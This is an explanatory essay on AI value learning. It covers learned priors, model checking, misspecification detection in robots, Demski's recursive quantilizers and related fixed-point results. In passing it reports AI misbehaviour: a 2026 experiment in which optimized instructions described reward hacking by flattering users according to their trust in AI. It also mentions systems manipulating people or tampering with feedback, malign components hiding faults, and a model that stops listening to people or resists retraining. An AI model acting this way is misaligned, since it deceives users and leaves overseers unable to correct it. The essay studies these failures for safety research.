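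| Background assumption | Plausibility, according to the judges | Score (natural logarithms) | Chance of a gentle pick at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of picks are gentle after distressing messages, 10% after others | 0.1 | −8.8 | 90% |
| 90% of picks are gentle in the evening, 10% during the day | 0.001 | −13.4 | 10% |
| Users pick at random | 0.5 | −14.6 | 50% |

The theories about distress and about evenings fit the records equally well, so their order in the ranking depends only on the judges' opinion. The judges initially found the theory of random picking the most plausible, but it ranks last because it fits the records so badly.

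A full Bayesian would average over all three assumptions and predict a gentle pick with probability 0.89, almost the same as the winner's 0.90. Christiano wants Z itself to express this kind of uncertainty, for example by giving a range for an unknown quantity. The plausibility term then becomes a penalty for how far Z's probabilities depart from people's prior. Barnes explains that with this change, the result matches a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

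The update rule is still Bayes' theorem, but people supply the prior and the likelihoods. Any account of values that someone can write down can enter the search, so nobody has to list the candidates beforehand. The people judging these accounts can also contribute normative assumptions that behaviour can't reveal. For example, they would probably reject the theory that users always pick the reply they like less, even if it fitted every click.

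### Judging a text too long to read

A few pages can't contain everything that a large network learns from billions of cases. Christiano therefore considers a Z as long as a library, which another network would write piece by piece on request. People would consult it through debate or amplification. In debate, two models argue before a human judge and cite short passages from Z. In amplification, models help a person with a hard question by answering parts of it.

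Using a long text, Z, for a single prediction seems feasible because only a few passages are relevant. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, judging whether the whole text is plausible is much harder. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% probable, the chance that they are all true is about 0.00004. If the statements are all true or all false together, the chance is 0.99. A judge therefore has to know how the statements depend on one another, but can only think about a few at a time.

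The essay uses a four-sided die to show how this can go wrong. Any two of the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4" are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead "the result is 2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can't be. A judge who examined the statements in pairs would see no difference, and a dishonest debater could use the pairs to defend a text that can't be true. Irving, Shah and Hubinger studied this problem in 2022 and hoped that judgements about small groups of statements might be enough, but designers would need to know when they aren't.

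The search method is also a fixed choice. Text has no gradient for an optimiser to follow, so Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose candidates and training a network to imitate how those people explore. The judges may never see an assumption that neither the people nor the network would propose.

About a year after his proposal, Christiano wrote in a comment that he had become less optimistic about condensing a huge Z in another network. He expected Z would have to resemble the original network's structure and be roughly as large. Barnes describes one form this could take, a network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the notes fit the network's connections. They could reject a "husky detector" that responded to a snow detector and ignored ears, tail and coat. This approach depends on progress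 in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, and nobody yet knows whether notes could explain everything a large network has learned.

### Errors in the judges and their imitators

*Learning Normativity* accepts that learning the prior from people might go 99% of the way, but objects that "Humans don't perfectly endorse their own reactions." Some of their judgements are wrong by their own standards, and a network that imitates them will copy those too. The essay compares this with how children learn a language. They learn correct usage despite hearing plenty of mistakes, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. A learner can't improve on its judges in this way if it treats their answers as final.

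In the example, suppose the judges were careless and gave the evening theory a plausibility of 0.2 instead of 0.001. It would then have the best score, −8.1, and the assistant would send a blunt reply to the distressed person at noon. More records like the first 20 wouldn't correct this, because both theories fit them equally well. A single gentle pick after a distressing message at noon would correct it, because that pick is nine times as probable under the distress theory. The objection is therefore most serious for questions on which no such evidence will arrive, which are also the questions that most need a human prior.

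The imitating networks can also give rare but catastrophic answers. Commenting on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then has to answer 10N more questions. If each answer has a 1/(10N) probability of being catastrophic, the network has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving a catastrophic answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers and that rare failures need a separate solution.

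### A partial test

Barnes said on a podcast that the idea seemed the right sort of direction, but that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. The closest experiment is probably *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026), which stores what a system learns in readable text. The experiment was not designed to test Christiano's proposal, and no human judges rate how plausible the texts are. A commenter who noticed the resemblance knew of no experiments on the proposal itself.

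In these experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to increase that model's reward, without changing its weights. Each of the three tasks had a deliberately flawed reward function. In one, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before. The resulting instructions described the whole scheme, which was to look through the records of earlier conversations, tell believers that their suspicions were true, and tell sceptics that theirs were false. Models trained on the same task by ordinary reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they sorted users by trust. Across all three tasks, a large majority of the instructions that led to frequent cheating described it. Trained models that cheated about as often described it less consistently in their reasoning.

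Readable instructions are also easy to edit. When the researchers had a language model delete the exploitative lines, cheating fell and useful advice generally remained, though leftover phrases sometimes still caused cheating. But in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. That supports one of Christiano's own worries, that a learner restricted to what people can read may not perform as well as an unrestricted one.

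### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

People can also look for missing assumptions after fitting a model to data. Statisticians do this with a posterior predictive check, in which they use the fitted model to simulate new data and compare the simulations with the real data.

The user from the earlier example likes blunt replies about code and gentle ones about health, but the assistant knows only the original blunt and gentle types. The user picks the blunt reply in eight of ten conversations about code and in two of ten about health. As before, the blunt and gentle picks cancel, so the probability of the blunt type stays at 0.2 and the posterior shows no sign of a problem.

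To check the model, the designer simulates many users, 20% of them blunt types and 80% gentle types, each with ten conversations on each topic. Neither type's choices depend on the topic, so a simulated user usually makes similar numbers of blunt picks about code and about health. The real user made six more blunt picks about code than about health. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated users have a gap that large in that direction.

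The designer now adds a third type of user, who prefers blunt replies about code and gentle ones about health, and picks the preferred version 80% of the time. Before this, the type had a probability of zero, which no number of picks could have changed. The designer gives it 1%, taken proportionally from the other two. The 20 picks are 4,096 (4⁶) times as probable under the new type as under either old one, so its probability rises to 98%. That figure is somewhat too high, because the designer invented the type after seeing the picks. The user's next few picks would be a fairer test.

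In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that this kind of checking and revision falls outside Bayesian updating. Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses in a model, and their probabilities add up to one even if all of them fit badly. They imagine a Bayesian agent that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true and learns only by conditioning on data. The statistician who uses this agent does not believe that any of the hypotheses is exactly true. Gelman and Shalizi call this mismatch the Bayesian principal-agent problem, after the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interests.

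Their main example comes from Gelman's research on American voters. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that this model didn't fit. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, especially for separate estimates by ethnic group, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

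A committed Bayesian could reply that the prior should have included the assistant's third type from the start. That is a fair criticism of this toy example, but including every relevant type is very hard when modeling real people. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a social science model that came close to including every systematic influence.

If every model is wrong to some degree, enough data will make any of them fail. In *Comment*, Gelman (2008) therefore uses checks to explore how a model and the data differ, and recommends them for the upper levels of hierarchical models too. Such checks could help when a hyperprior leaves out a possibility. For example, suppose the assistant is almost certain that its users come from community A, but they really come from the unlisted third community. A check would simulate 1,000 new users and get about 800 blunt picks, almost never fewer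 than 750. The real users made about 500, so the error would be obvious.

But a check only compares predictions with behaviour, so it can't detect a model that predicts every click correctly while getting the user's preferences backwards. People also have to do the most creative step, which is thinking of a better model once the old one fails. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his own philosophy of statistics underdeveloped.

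### A robot that notices a poor fit

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect a bad model automatically. A robot arm learns what a person wants from demonstrations, or from pushes that correct it during a task. It has a short list of features that the person might care about, such as efficient movement, keeping a cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. If someone wants the cup kept away from their body, which isn't on the list, most learning methods would treat their demonstration as evidence about which of the listed goals is right.

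The robot's model gives a movement x a probability proportional to

exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

where Φ(x) measures the listed features, θ says how much each one costs, and β says how closely the person's movements follow those costs. Designers usually fix β. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead keeps probabilities for combinations of θ and β. When β is zero, every movement is equally probable whatever θ is, so the demonstration has no effect on what the robot believes about θ. If low values of β are the most probable for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person well. The robot can then raise a flag.

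The same method would work for the assistant before anyone adds the third type. Suppose the designer has the assistant consider two rates at which users pick their preferred version, 80% and 50%, and treat them as equally likely at first. The 20 picks by the user with different tastes for code and health are about 87 times as probable at 50% as at 80%. The assistant becomes 99% sure that its two types don't help predict this user's picks, and it leaves the probability of the blunt type at 0.2.

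Bobu and colleagues first tried three demonstrations. A simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led the robot to give the right goal a high probability, with the highest available β. When a person demonstrated the same goal less precisely, the robot still identified it, but with a lower β. The third demonstration was a perfect one of keeping the cup away from someone's body, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The robot then spread the probability almost evenly over all the listed goals, at the lowest values of β.

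They then asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a shelf to just above a table, and analysed four situations. When the goal was to avoid the laptop, a goal on the robot's list, one person's demonstration was enough for high confidence in the right goal. Combining all the demonstrations lowered β slightly because some people had demonstrated the goal less well.

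The robot has to respond to corrections while it is moving, so it uses a quicker method for them. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the person seems to have used much more effort than necessary, they probably wanted something else. The researchers calibrated this comparison with practice sessions in which they had told people what to aim for. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that its features explain the push, so a probability of 0.1 makes the change one tenth as large. In one example, a person kept trying to hold the cup upright, which was not a listed feature. A robot with a fixed β wrongly changed the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its movements began to oscillate. The new method largely avoided this.

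The robot avoided learning something false, but it still did not learn to keep the cup upright. A person would have to add the missing feature. In the meantime, Bobu and colleagues suggest, the robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding corrections would be a poor policy for a system that learns values, because it would ignore the people whose values its designers had overlooked.

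The method can also confuse a missing feature with a clumsy demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to get worse with longer lists of features, because some listed goal will explain almost any single input fairly well. The robot would then need many varied inputs to detect that no single goal explains them all. The experiments covered only movement tasks with few features, and a person's values are far more complicated.

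### Who can change the check

Critics of extra levels can fairly say that an automated check is one more fixed rule. Bobu and colleagues' robot raises its flag at a threshold the designer sets in advance. The designer also chooses what to compare, which can determine whether the check detects a missing value. If the assistant's designer had counted blunt picks without separating them by topic, the count for the user with different tastes for code and health would have looked normal. That user made ten blunt picks, and about 20% of simulated users make ten or more.

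If the assistant flags every user with a gap of six or more between topics, in either direction, it will flag about 1,880 in every million users whom its original model describes perfectly. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more people whose values are absent from the model.

The criticism applies fully to a check that runs without supervision, but people can change a check when they notice something it missed. Gelman and his colleagues looked at graphs and discovered that the effect of income varied by state, a pattern they had not needed to specify in advance. Someone who reads complaints about harsh replies to medical questions might similarly think to separate the assistant's records by topic.

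However, people are slow, often disagree about what counts as a failure, and can examine only a small part of what a large system does. They can also be influenced, so a learning process that they can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Leaving the final check to people avoids the need for a perfect written rule, but it works only if they stay well informed and the system accepts their changes.

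Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes in ordinary language the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, but says that parts of it will probably look mistaken in retrospect and that it intends to revise it. Its staff can add a value that earlier versions left out by writing it in, whatever probability anyone gave it before. The models' behaviour changes only when Anthropic trains them on the new version, and the company then has to test whether the training worked.

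The constitution also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. One of its reasons is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. If such a model also resisted retraining, rewriting the constitution would not correct its values.

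## Learning at every level at once

Each attempt so far has a level that feedback does not change, such as the hyperprior's list of priors, the tasks in meta-learning or the test that ranks self-modifying agents. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit), asked whether a system could do without such a level. His 2020 essay *Learning Normativity* sets out what this would require and makes a first attempt at a design.

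### Moving the specification up a level

Demski describes a sequence of ways to give a machine values. The first is to write the values down, but nobody knows what to write, and a powerful optimiser would exploit any gap between the written values and the real ones. The next is to have the machine learn the values, but someone must then specify how it should learn, and an error in that specification may lead it to manipulate people or tamper with its own feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also shows that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their mistakes.

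The next step is to have the machine learn how to learn values, from information people give it about how to interpret them. This also needs a loss function, to measure how well the machine is learning to learn. The designer could have the machine learn that loss function too, and so on without end.

Demski thinks each step helps because people can give useful feedback at every level. A user might tell the assistant, bluntly or gently, that an answer was too harsh. An engineer might say that it reads too much into single clicks, and a colleague might add that it takes too long to change how it interprets them. None of these people could write a perfect rule for their level, but the assistant would do better by learning from all of them.

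A system can't learn infinitely many levels separately, so it has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is a good starting point at every level above the lowest. Demski therefore wants to combine all the levels into a single learner.

### Feedback on the whole process

Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, because a good answer can come from bad reasoning. If designers added a component that received such criticism and corrected the rest of the system, nothing would correct that component. He therefore requires that people can give this kind of feedback on every part that can change the system's behaviour.

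Bayesian learners handle criticism of their hypotheses badly. Suppose the assistant has ten hypotheses about its user, each with a probability of 10%, and five of them imply that the answer to a leading question proves what the user wants. An engineer notices this fault in one of the five and rules that hypothesis out. The probabilities of the remaining nine must still add up to 100%, so each rises to 11.1%, including those of the four with the same fault, which a person would now consider less likely.

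To do better, the assistant would need a model of what makes a hypothesis bad, so that it could generalise from examples. But that model becomes a new top level unless people can criticise it in the same way.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Demski's design uses quantilizers. An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score, so it exploits any error in the scores. A quantilizer picks at random from the options near the top. It has three inputs:

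- a value function, which scores the options
- a safe distribution, a source of options that are seldom catastrophic, such as a model of what people usually do
- a number q, the share of the safe distribution that it keeps.

Suppose the assistant has ten draft replies, all equally likely under its safe distribution. One draft would frighten the user into agreeing with everything, and the value function wrongly ranks it first.

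| Share kept (q) | Drafts it picks from | Chance of the frightening draft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 20% |
| 20% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 | 100% |

If catastrophic options have a total probability of c under the safe distribution, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most c/q. For example, when c is one in 10,000 and q is 0.1, the risk is at most one in 1,000. This limit holds however bad the value function is, which helps a designer who does not expect to write a perfect one, though the designer now depends on the safe distribution.

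### Quantilizers that choose their own inputs

A designer who trusts none of the three inputs can have other quantilizers choose them. Those quantilizers need inputs as well, which leads to another endless series. To treat all its levels alike, Demski puts everything into one bundle, which contains an output (such as a reply or a plan), a value function, a safe distribution and a value of q. The value function scores whole bundles, and the safe distribution generates whole bundles. Each step then works as follows:

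1. Draw three bundles.
2. Take the value function from the first, the safe distribution from the second and q from the third.
3. Quantilize with these inputs to get a new bundle.
4. Use the new bundle as an input to a later step or, at the end, give its output to the user.

One step needs three starting bundles, and each further step triples that number, so ten steps need 59,049. Demski replaces the infinite tree with a stationary distribution. If all three input bundles come from this distribution, the new bundle follows it too, so adding another level would not change the distribution. The system can draw one bundle from it and use the output. The stationary distribution is a fixed point of quantilization, much as Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of meta-training.

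A toy version shows how the levels can behave. Suppose every bundle is either sound or unsound, and a new bundle is sound if at least two of its three inputs are. If a share p of the bundles is sound at one level, the share at the next is

3p² − 2p³

| Steps taken | Start at 0.6 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.5 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.5 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
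| 7 | More than 0.9999 | 0.5 | Less than 0.0001 |

The process has three stationary distributions, with shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the starting share determines which one it approaches. In most of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's endless hierarchies, the influence of the top level fades, but here a small difference in the starting share grows.

People steer Demski's system through its initial distribution. The system assigns probabilities to many possible initial distributions, and feedback against a bundle lowers the probability of the distributions that tend to produce that bundle. A complaint about a reply counts against bundles that contain the reply. Evidence about people's values counts in favour of bundles whose value functions fit it, and advice on how to judge value functions counts in favour of bundles that follow it when judging other bundles. A value function can also examine another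 bundle's code, so people can teach it to give suspicious code a low score.

All this would take a great deal of computing. The only method Demski knows is to build a large tree and run it many times for each initial distribution.

### What stayed fixed

The design's biggest failure, in Demski's own view, is that it cannot reinterpret feedback. Someone has to decide how each comment changes the probabilities of bundles, and that translation is then fixed. For example, a designer might count "I suppose that's fine" as approval. The system could later learn that people often say this when they are disappointed, and use that knowledge to interpret other data. But each time a user said it, the system would still update as if they had approved.

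Demski's second concern is that a malign bundle in the initial distribution could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults, and then disappear from later generations. Feedback against the original bundle would have no effect because it would no longer occur in the stationary distribution. People could remove it from the initial distribution by hand, but the system would learn nothing general from this, because no earlier bundle had selected it.

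The only solution Demski could see was to assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions, which amounts to assuming that the process starts in one. A bad bundle at the start would then also occur at every later stage, where feedback could reach it. But there would be "lots of crazy fixed points", and he did not know how to work with them directly, without running code that might be malign.

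### A second version

Demski tried to repair the design in December 2020, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The bundles become question-answering systems that can also propose a value function or a safe distribution. People supply the first value function and the first safe distribution. Human feedback always shapes the start of the process, because the first round takes it literally. Its meaning is no longer fixed, though, because in later rounds the systems selected so far supply the value function and the safe distribution, and they can interpret the same feedback in light of context and what people usually mean.

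In practice, the system would alternate between quantilizing and training a faster model to imitate the result, while people watched its behaviour and added feedback. Demski warns that after too many rounds with too little feedback, the system may become sure that people are mistaken and stop listening to them. He does not know how designers could tell when the system was close to that point.

He also came to doubt that quantilizers were the right place to start, because repetition weakens their safety guarantee. If the safe distribution carries a risk of 0.001 and q is 0.1, one round has a risk of at most 0.01. If the next safe distribution is only as safe as that result, the bound rises to 0.1 after the second round and to 1, which guarantees nothing, after the third.

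The risk might instead fall if each round got better at recognising catastrophes. In a comment on his own essay, Demski suggests that the process should continue only if each new system is substantially safer than the last, perhaps with half the risk. If the first round's risk were 0.01, the total risk would then stay below 0.02, however many rounds followed. But the earlier systems would have to estimate these risks, so one bad estimate could cause a catastrophe.

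Random choices can also make the system's values drift. In the second version, each new system depends on two earlier ones, and Demski points out that if either is bad enough, the result will be bad too. Suppose a new system is sound only if both earlier ones are. If a share p of the systems is sound, the share after one round is p². Starting from 99%, it falls to 28% after seven rounds and to almost nothing after ten. The process therefore needs a way for good systems to correct the errors of bad ones.

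Another problem is that there may be many coherent sets of values besides our own. If one randomly generated system in a million is capable and shares our values, and nine in a million are just as coherent but have disastrous values, then c is at least nine in a million. Picking out the good one requires a q of about one in a million, so c/q is at least about 9 and the bound is uninformative. Demski suggests searching only for small changes to a system that is already good. That requires a distance measure that puts systems with reversed values far from the original. The length of the change doesn't work as this measure, because reversing the sign of a reward function takes only a few symbols.

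### Starting from communication

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had worked on the same problem and described his approach in a comment on *Learning Normativity*. He would start with a communication prior, the assumption that someone is trying to tell the system something. The system would then try to infer why that person chose one message over the others available.

For example, a user may want blunt replies about everything or only about code, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The user writes "be blunt about code". Both kinds of user want that, so on a literal reading the probabilities stay at 0.5. But a user who wanted blunt replies about everything could have written "be blunt", which would have raised the probability of that preference to 1. If the user chose the clearest message available, they must want blunt replies only about code. Further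 rounds of this reasoning don't change the probabilities, so this endless series ("the user knows that the assistant knows…") also reaches a fixed point.

People do not communicate perfectly, so Wentworth would use a rough model of how they choose their words. The system might treat its own source code as a message from its designers. It could then notice that a line was probably a mistake and do what the designers meant instead.

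Demski agreed that his own design lacked something essential, because it didn't account for people trying to communicate. But he objected that Wentworth's approach fixes one model of communication at the start, and the system might never get beyond it. The system could perhaps revise that model by treating the source code as a message, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and added that there was essentially no theory of how an AI could move beyond its first model.

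### Whether every level is necessary

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that a system needs to learn at every level. When thinking in the abstract, people often miss considerations that they would notice in a concrete case, so their feedback at high levels may be poor. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the reviewer asked why a system shouldn't stop at the fifth level if nobody could give useful feedback above it.

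Demski answered that the system should be able to accept feedback at any level, without requiring it at every level. It could learn at the lower levels what manipulation looks like and apply this higher up. People easily lose track when they reason at high levels, so the system should aim for the feedback they would give if they had more working memory, provided they would regard this as an improvement, rather than simply copy their reasoning.

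The reviewer had given the assumption that people are noisily rational as an example of a fixed rule that works well for interpreting feedback. Demski agreed that it suits current systems, but thought that a much more capable system would conclude from it that people value most whatever they do most often. That conclusion is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than good choices. The reviewer answered that a simple training method can produce a system with a more careful understanding than the method contains. For instance, developers could train a language model using the noisy-rationality assumption and still get a model that interprets instructions sensibly.

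Much of this disagreement is about how capable the system will be. The reviewer did not expect anyone to find a method that works however capable the system is, and preferred systems whose failures people can notice and repair, such as one that falls back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations that people extend over time. In such a system, a fixed level does little lasting harm because people can replace it. Demski thought that even a system slightly more capable than any human, with slightly wrong values, could influence people in ways they would not notice. Neither had experiments to settle the question.

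### A prior over every program

Demski gives no proof that his process reaches a good stationary distribution, but a related search in computer science has a proven outcome. That search concerns the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. The prior treats a computer's program as a string of random bits, so a particular program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of a sequence of data is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it. A 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.

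This prior gives some probability to every sequence that a program can produce, so nobody has to add missing hypotheses later. It also contains every computable kind of hierarchy, because the first part of a program can define a new language for the rest.

But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). If you toss a coin a million times, the shortest program that prints the results on an ordinary computer will almost certainly be about a million bits long, so that computer gives them a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. You could then design a second computer that prints exactly these results whenever its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer can do everything the first can, yet it gives the same results a probability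 of more than one half.

The choice of computer has only a limited effect on prediction. If the new computer can run all the old one's programs after a 100-bit translation, switching to it lowers the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The total extra logarithmic loss is therefore at most 100 bits, however much data arrive.

The choice of prior can do permanent damage in a system that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines the universal prior with a search for the most rewarding actions. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary policy. This prior assigns most of its probability to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates.

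Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. Its average reward is then 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. If the agent gives the threatening environment a probability of about 99%, it expects at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it keeps following the policy. It never learns that the threat isn't real, because both environments produce the same observations until it deviates. The agent gives the true environment a positive probability throughout, so the failure doesn't come from a prior probability of zero.

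The translation for running ordinary programs on this bad computer is only about seven bits long. Using this computer would add about seven bits to a predictor's total loss, but it makes the agent lose a third of the reward it could get by guessing, for as long as the agent runs. A value learner with a similar prior might never ask users whether its first account of their values was right, because it would expect asking to lead to disaster.

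There are exceptions. The threat of later punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and Leike and Hutter also exempt far-sighted agents in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent. Other agents need a reason to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. One exploration method that Leike and Hutter discuss is guaranteed to succeed eventually, but it requires the agent to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and a value learner's actions would affect people.

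### Computers that imitate one another

A designer could avoid such priors by using a natural computer, if there were a way to tell which computers are natural. One could count a computer as natural if short programs can translate to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the choice to the reference machine. Müller tried to do without a reference machine by weighting computers according to how easily other computers emulate them.

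Müller started from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The ordinary computer has to read the million coin-toss results before it can imitate the computer that has them built in, while that computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, a 1. He therefore imagined a random walk that starts at any computer. At each step, the current computer is fed random bits, and the walk moves to whichever computer it then imitates. If the walk has a stationary distribution, each computer's share of that distribution could serve as its weight, and averaging over all computers would give a prior that depends on none of them in particular.

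With only two computers, this would work well. Suppose the walk moves from the bad computer to the good one with probability 1/2 at each step, and back with probability 2⁻²⁰. In the long run, it spends only about two steps in a million at the bad computer, wherever it starts.

With all universal computers (those that can imitate any other), Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an endless series of computers, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The chance that it follows the series forever is

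1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at the first computer therefore has at least this chance of never returning. Since any universal computer can lead to any other, the walk's long-run share of time at each one is zero, so these shares can't form a probability distribution, which must add up to one. The top level can keep its influence in some endless hierarchies for the same reason that the walk may never return, which is that the shortfalls (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to a finite number.

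Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a chosen string of bits makes every computer in the set reset and behave like one chosen computer. The walk therefore keeps returning to that computer, but someone has to choose both the computer and the string.

No such set is uniquely natural either. If a set has a stationary distribution, we can consistently rename what its computers print, for example by exchanging the words "blunt" and "gentle". The renamed set also has a stationary distribution, with the probabilities of the two words exchanged, and nothing in the mathematics favours either set. Müller argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer must fail. Any new attempt would have to explain which names are right.

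### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Moral philosophers face a similar regress. Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty. They may also be unsure of that rule, of the rule for choosing among rules, and so on. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, this series leads to a definite value for each option.

Suppose a blunt reply is worth 10 if the user likes it and 0 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A neutral rule averages the two values, while a cautious rule gives three quarters of the weight to the worse one. The person deciding thinks each rule is equally likely to be right, at this level and every higher one.

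| Level of doubt | Value by the neutral rule | Value by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Second | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| Third | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Each level applies the two rules to the two values from the level before, and the gap between the values shrinks to a quarter of its size. The person can conclude that the blunt reply is worth about 3.33 without ever deciding which rule is right, and can send it if the alternative is worth less.

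Not every pair of rules leads to agreement. If one rule uses only the best case and the other only the worst, their values are 10 and 0 at every level. Trammell's conditions have to exclude such cases. He assumes that there are finitely many options and that a real number can express the value of each. The sizes of the differences between these values must also be meaningful, so a ranking isn't enough. His remaining conditions are too weak to single out one decision theory. He can weaken them further if the series continues beyond all the finite levels, as some infinite series in mathematics do.

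This kind of answer is not always sensible. If we replace the cautious rule with one that counts only the worst case, and give it a probability of only 10% at each level, the neutral rule's value falls from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and eventually to zero. This is Hume's repeated multiplication by 0.9 again. A rule the person thought very unlikely determines the answer because they kept the same small doubt at every level.

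### What a fixed point can settle

Demski, Müller and Trammell all try to replace an endless series of levels with a state that another level would leave unchanged. Müller proved that no such state exists in his case. If Demski limits the size of the programs, as he suggests, the number of possible bundles is finite, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one stationary distribution. Repeated quantilizing might not lead to it, however, and the designer would have to choose the size limit.

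Müller's theorem does not show that recursive quantilizers would fail without such a limit. Nothing scores the computers in his random walk, whereas a value function could reject a series of programs that only produced modified copies of themselves. Trammell's result isn't direct evidence that recursive quantilizers would succeed either. It is about the value of options to one person, whose probabilities for the rules are among its starting assumptions. Demski's system would have to learn the corresponding assumptions from feedback that may be wrong.

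Müller and Demski also look for stationary distributions with opposite aims. Müller wanted a single one that did not depend on the starting point, because any choice among several would be arbitrary. In Demski's first design, people's feedback works only by changing the probabilities of initial distributions. If every initial distribution led to the same stationary distribution, the feedback would not affect the result. Demski therefore needs several stationary distributions, so that the result depends on the starting point, as it does in the toy version.
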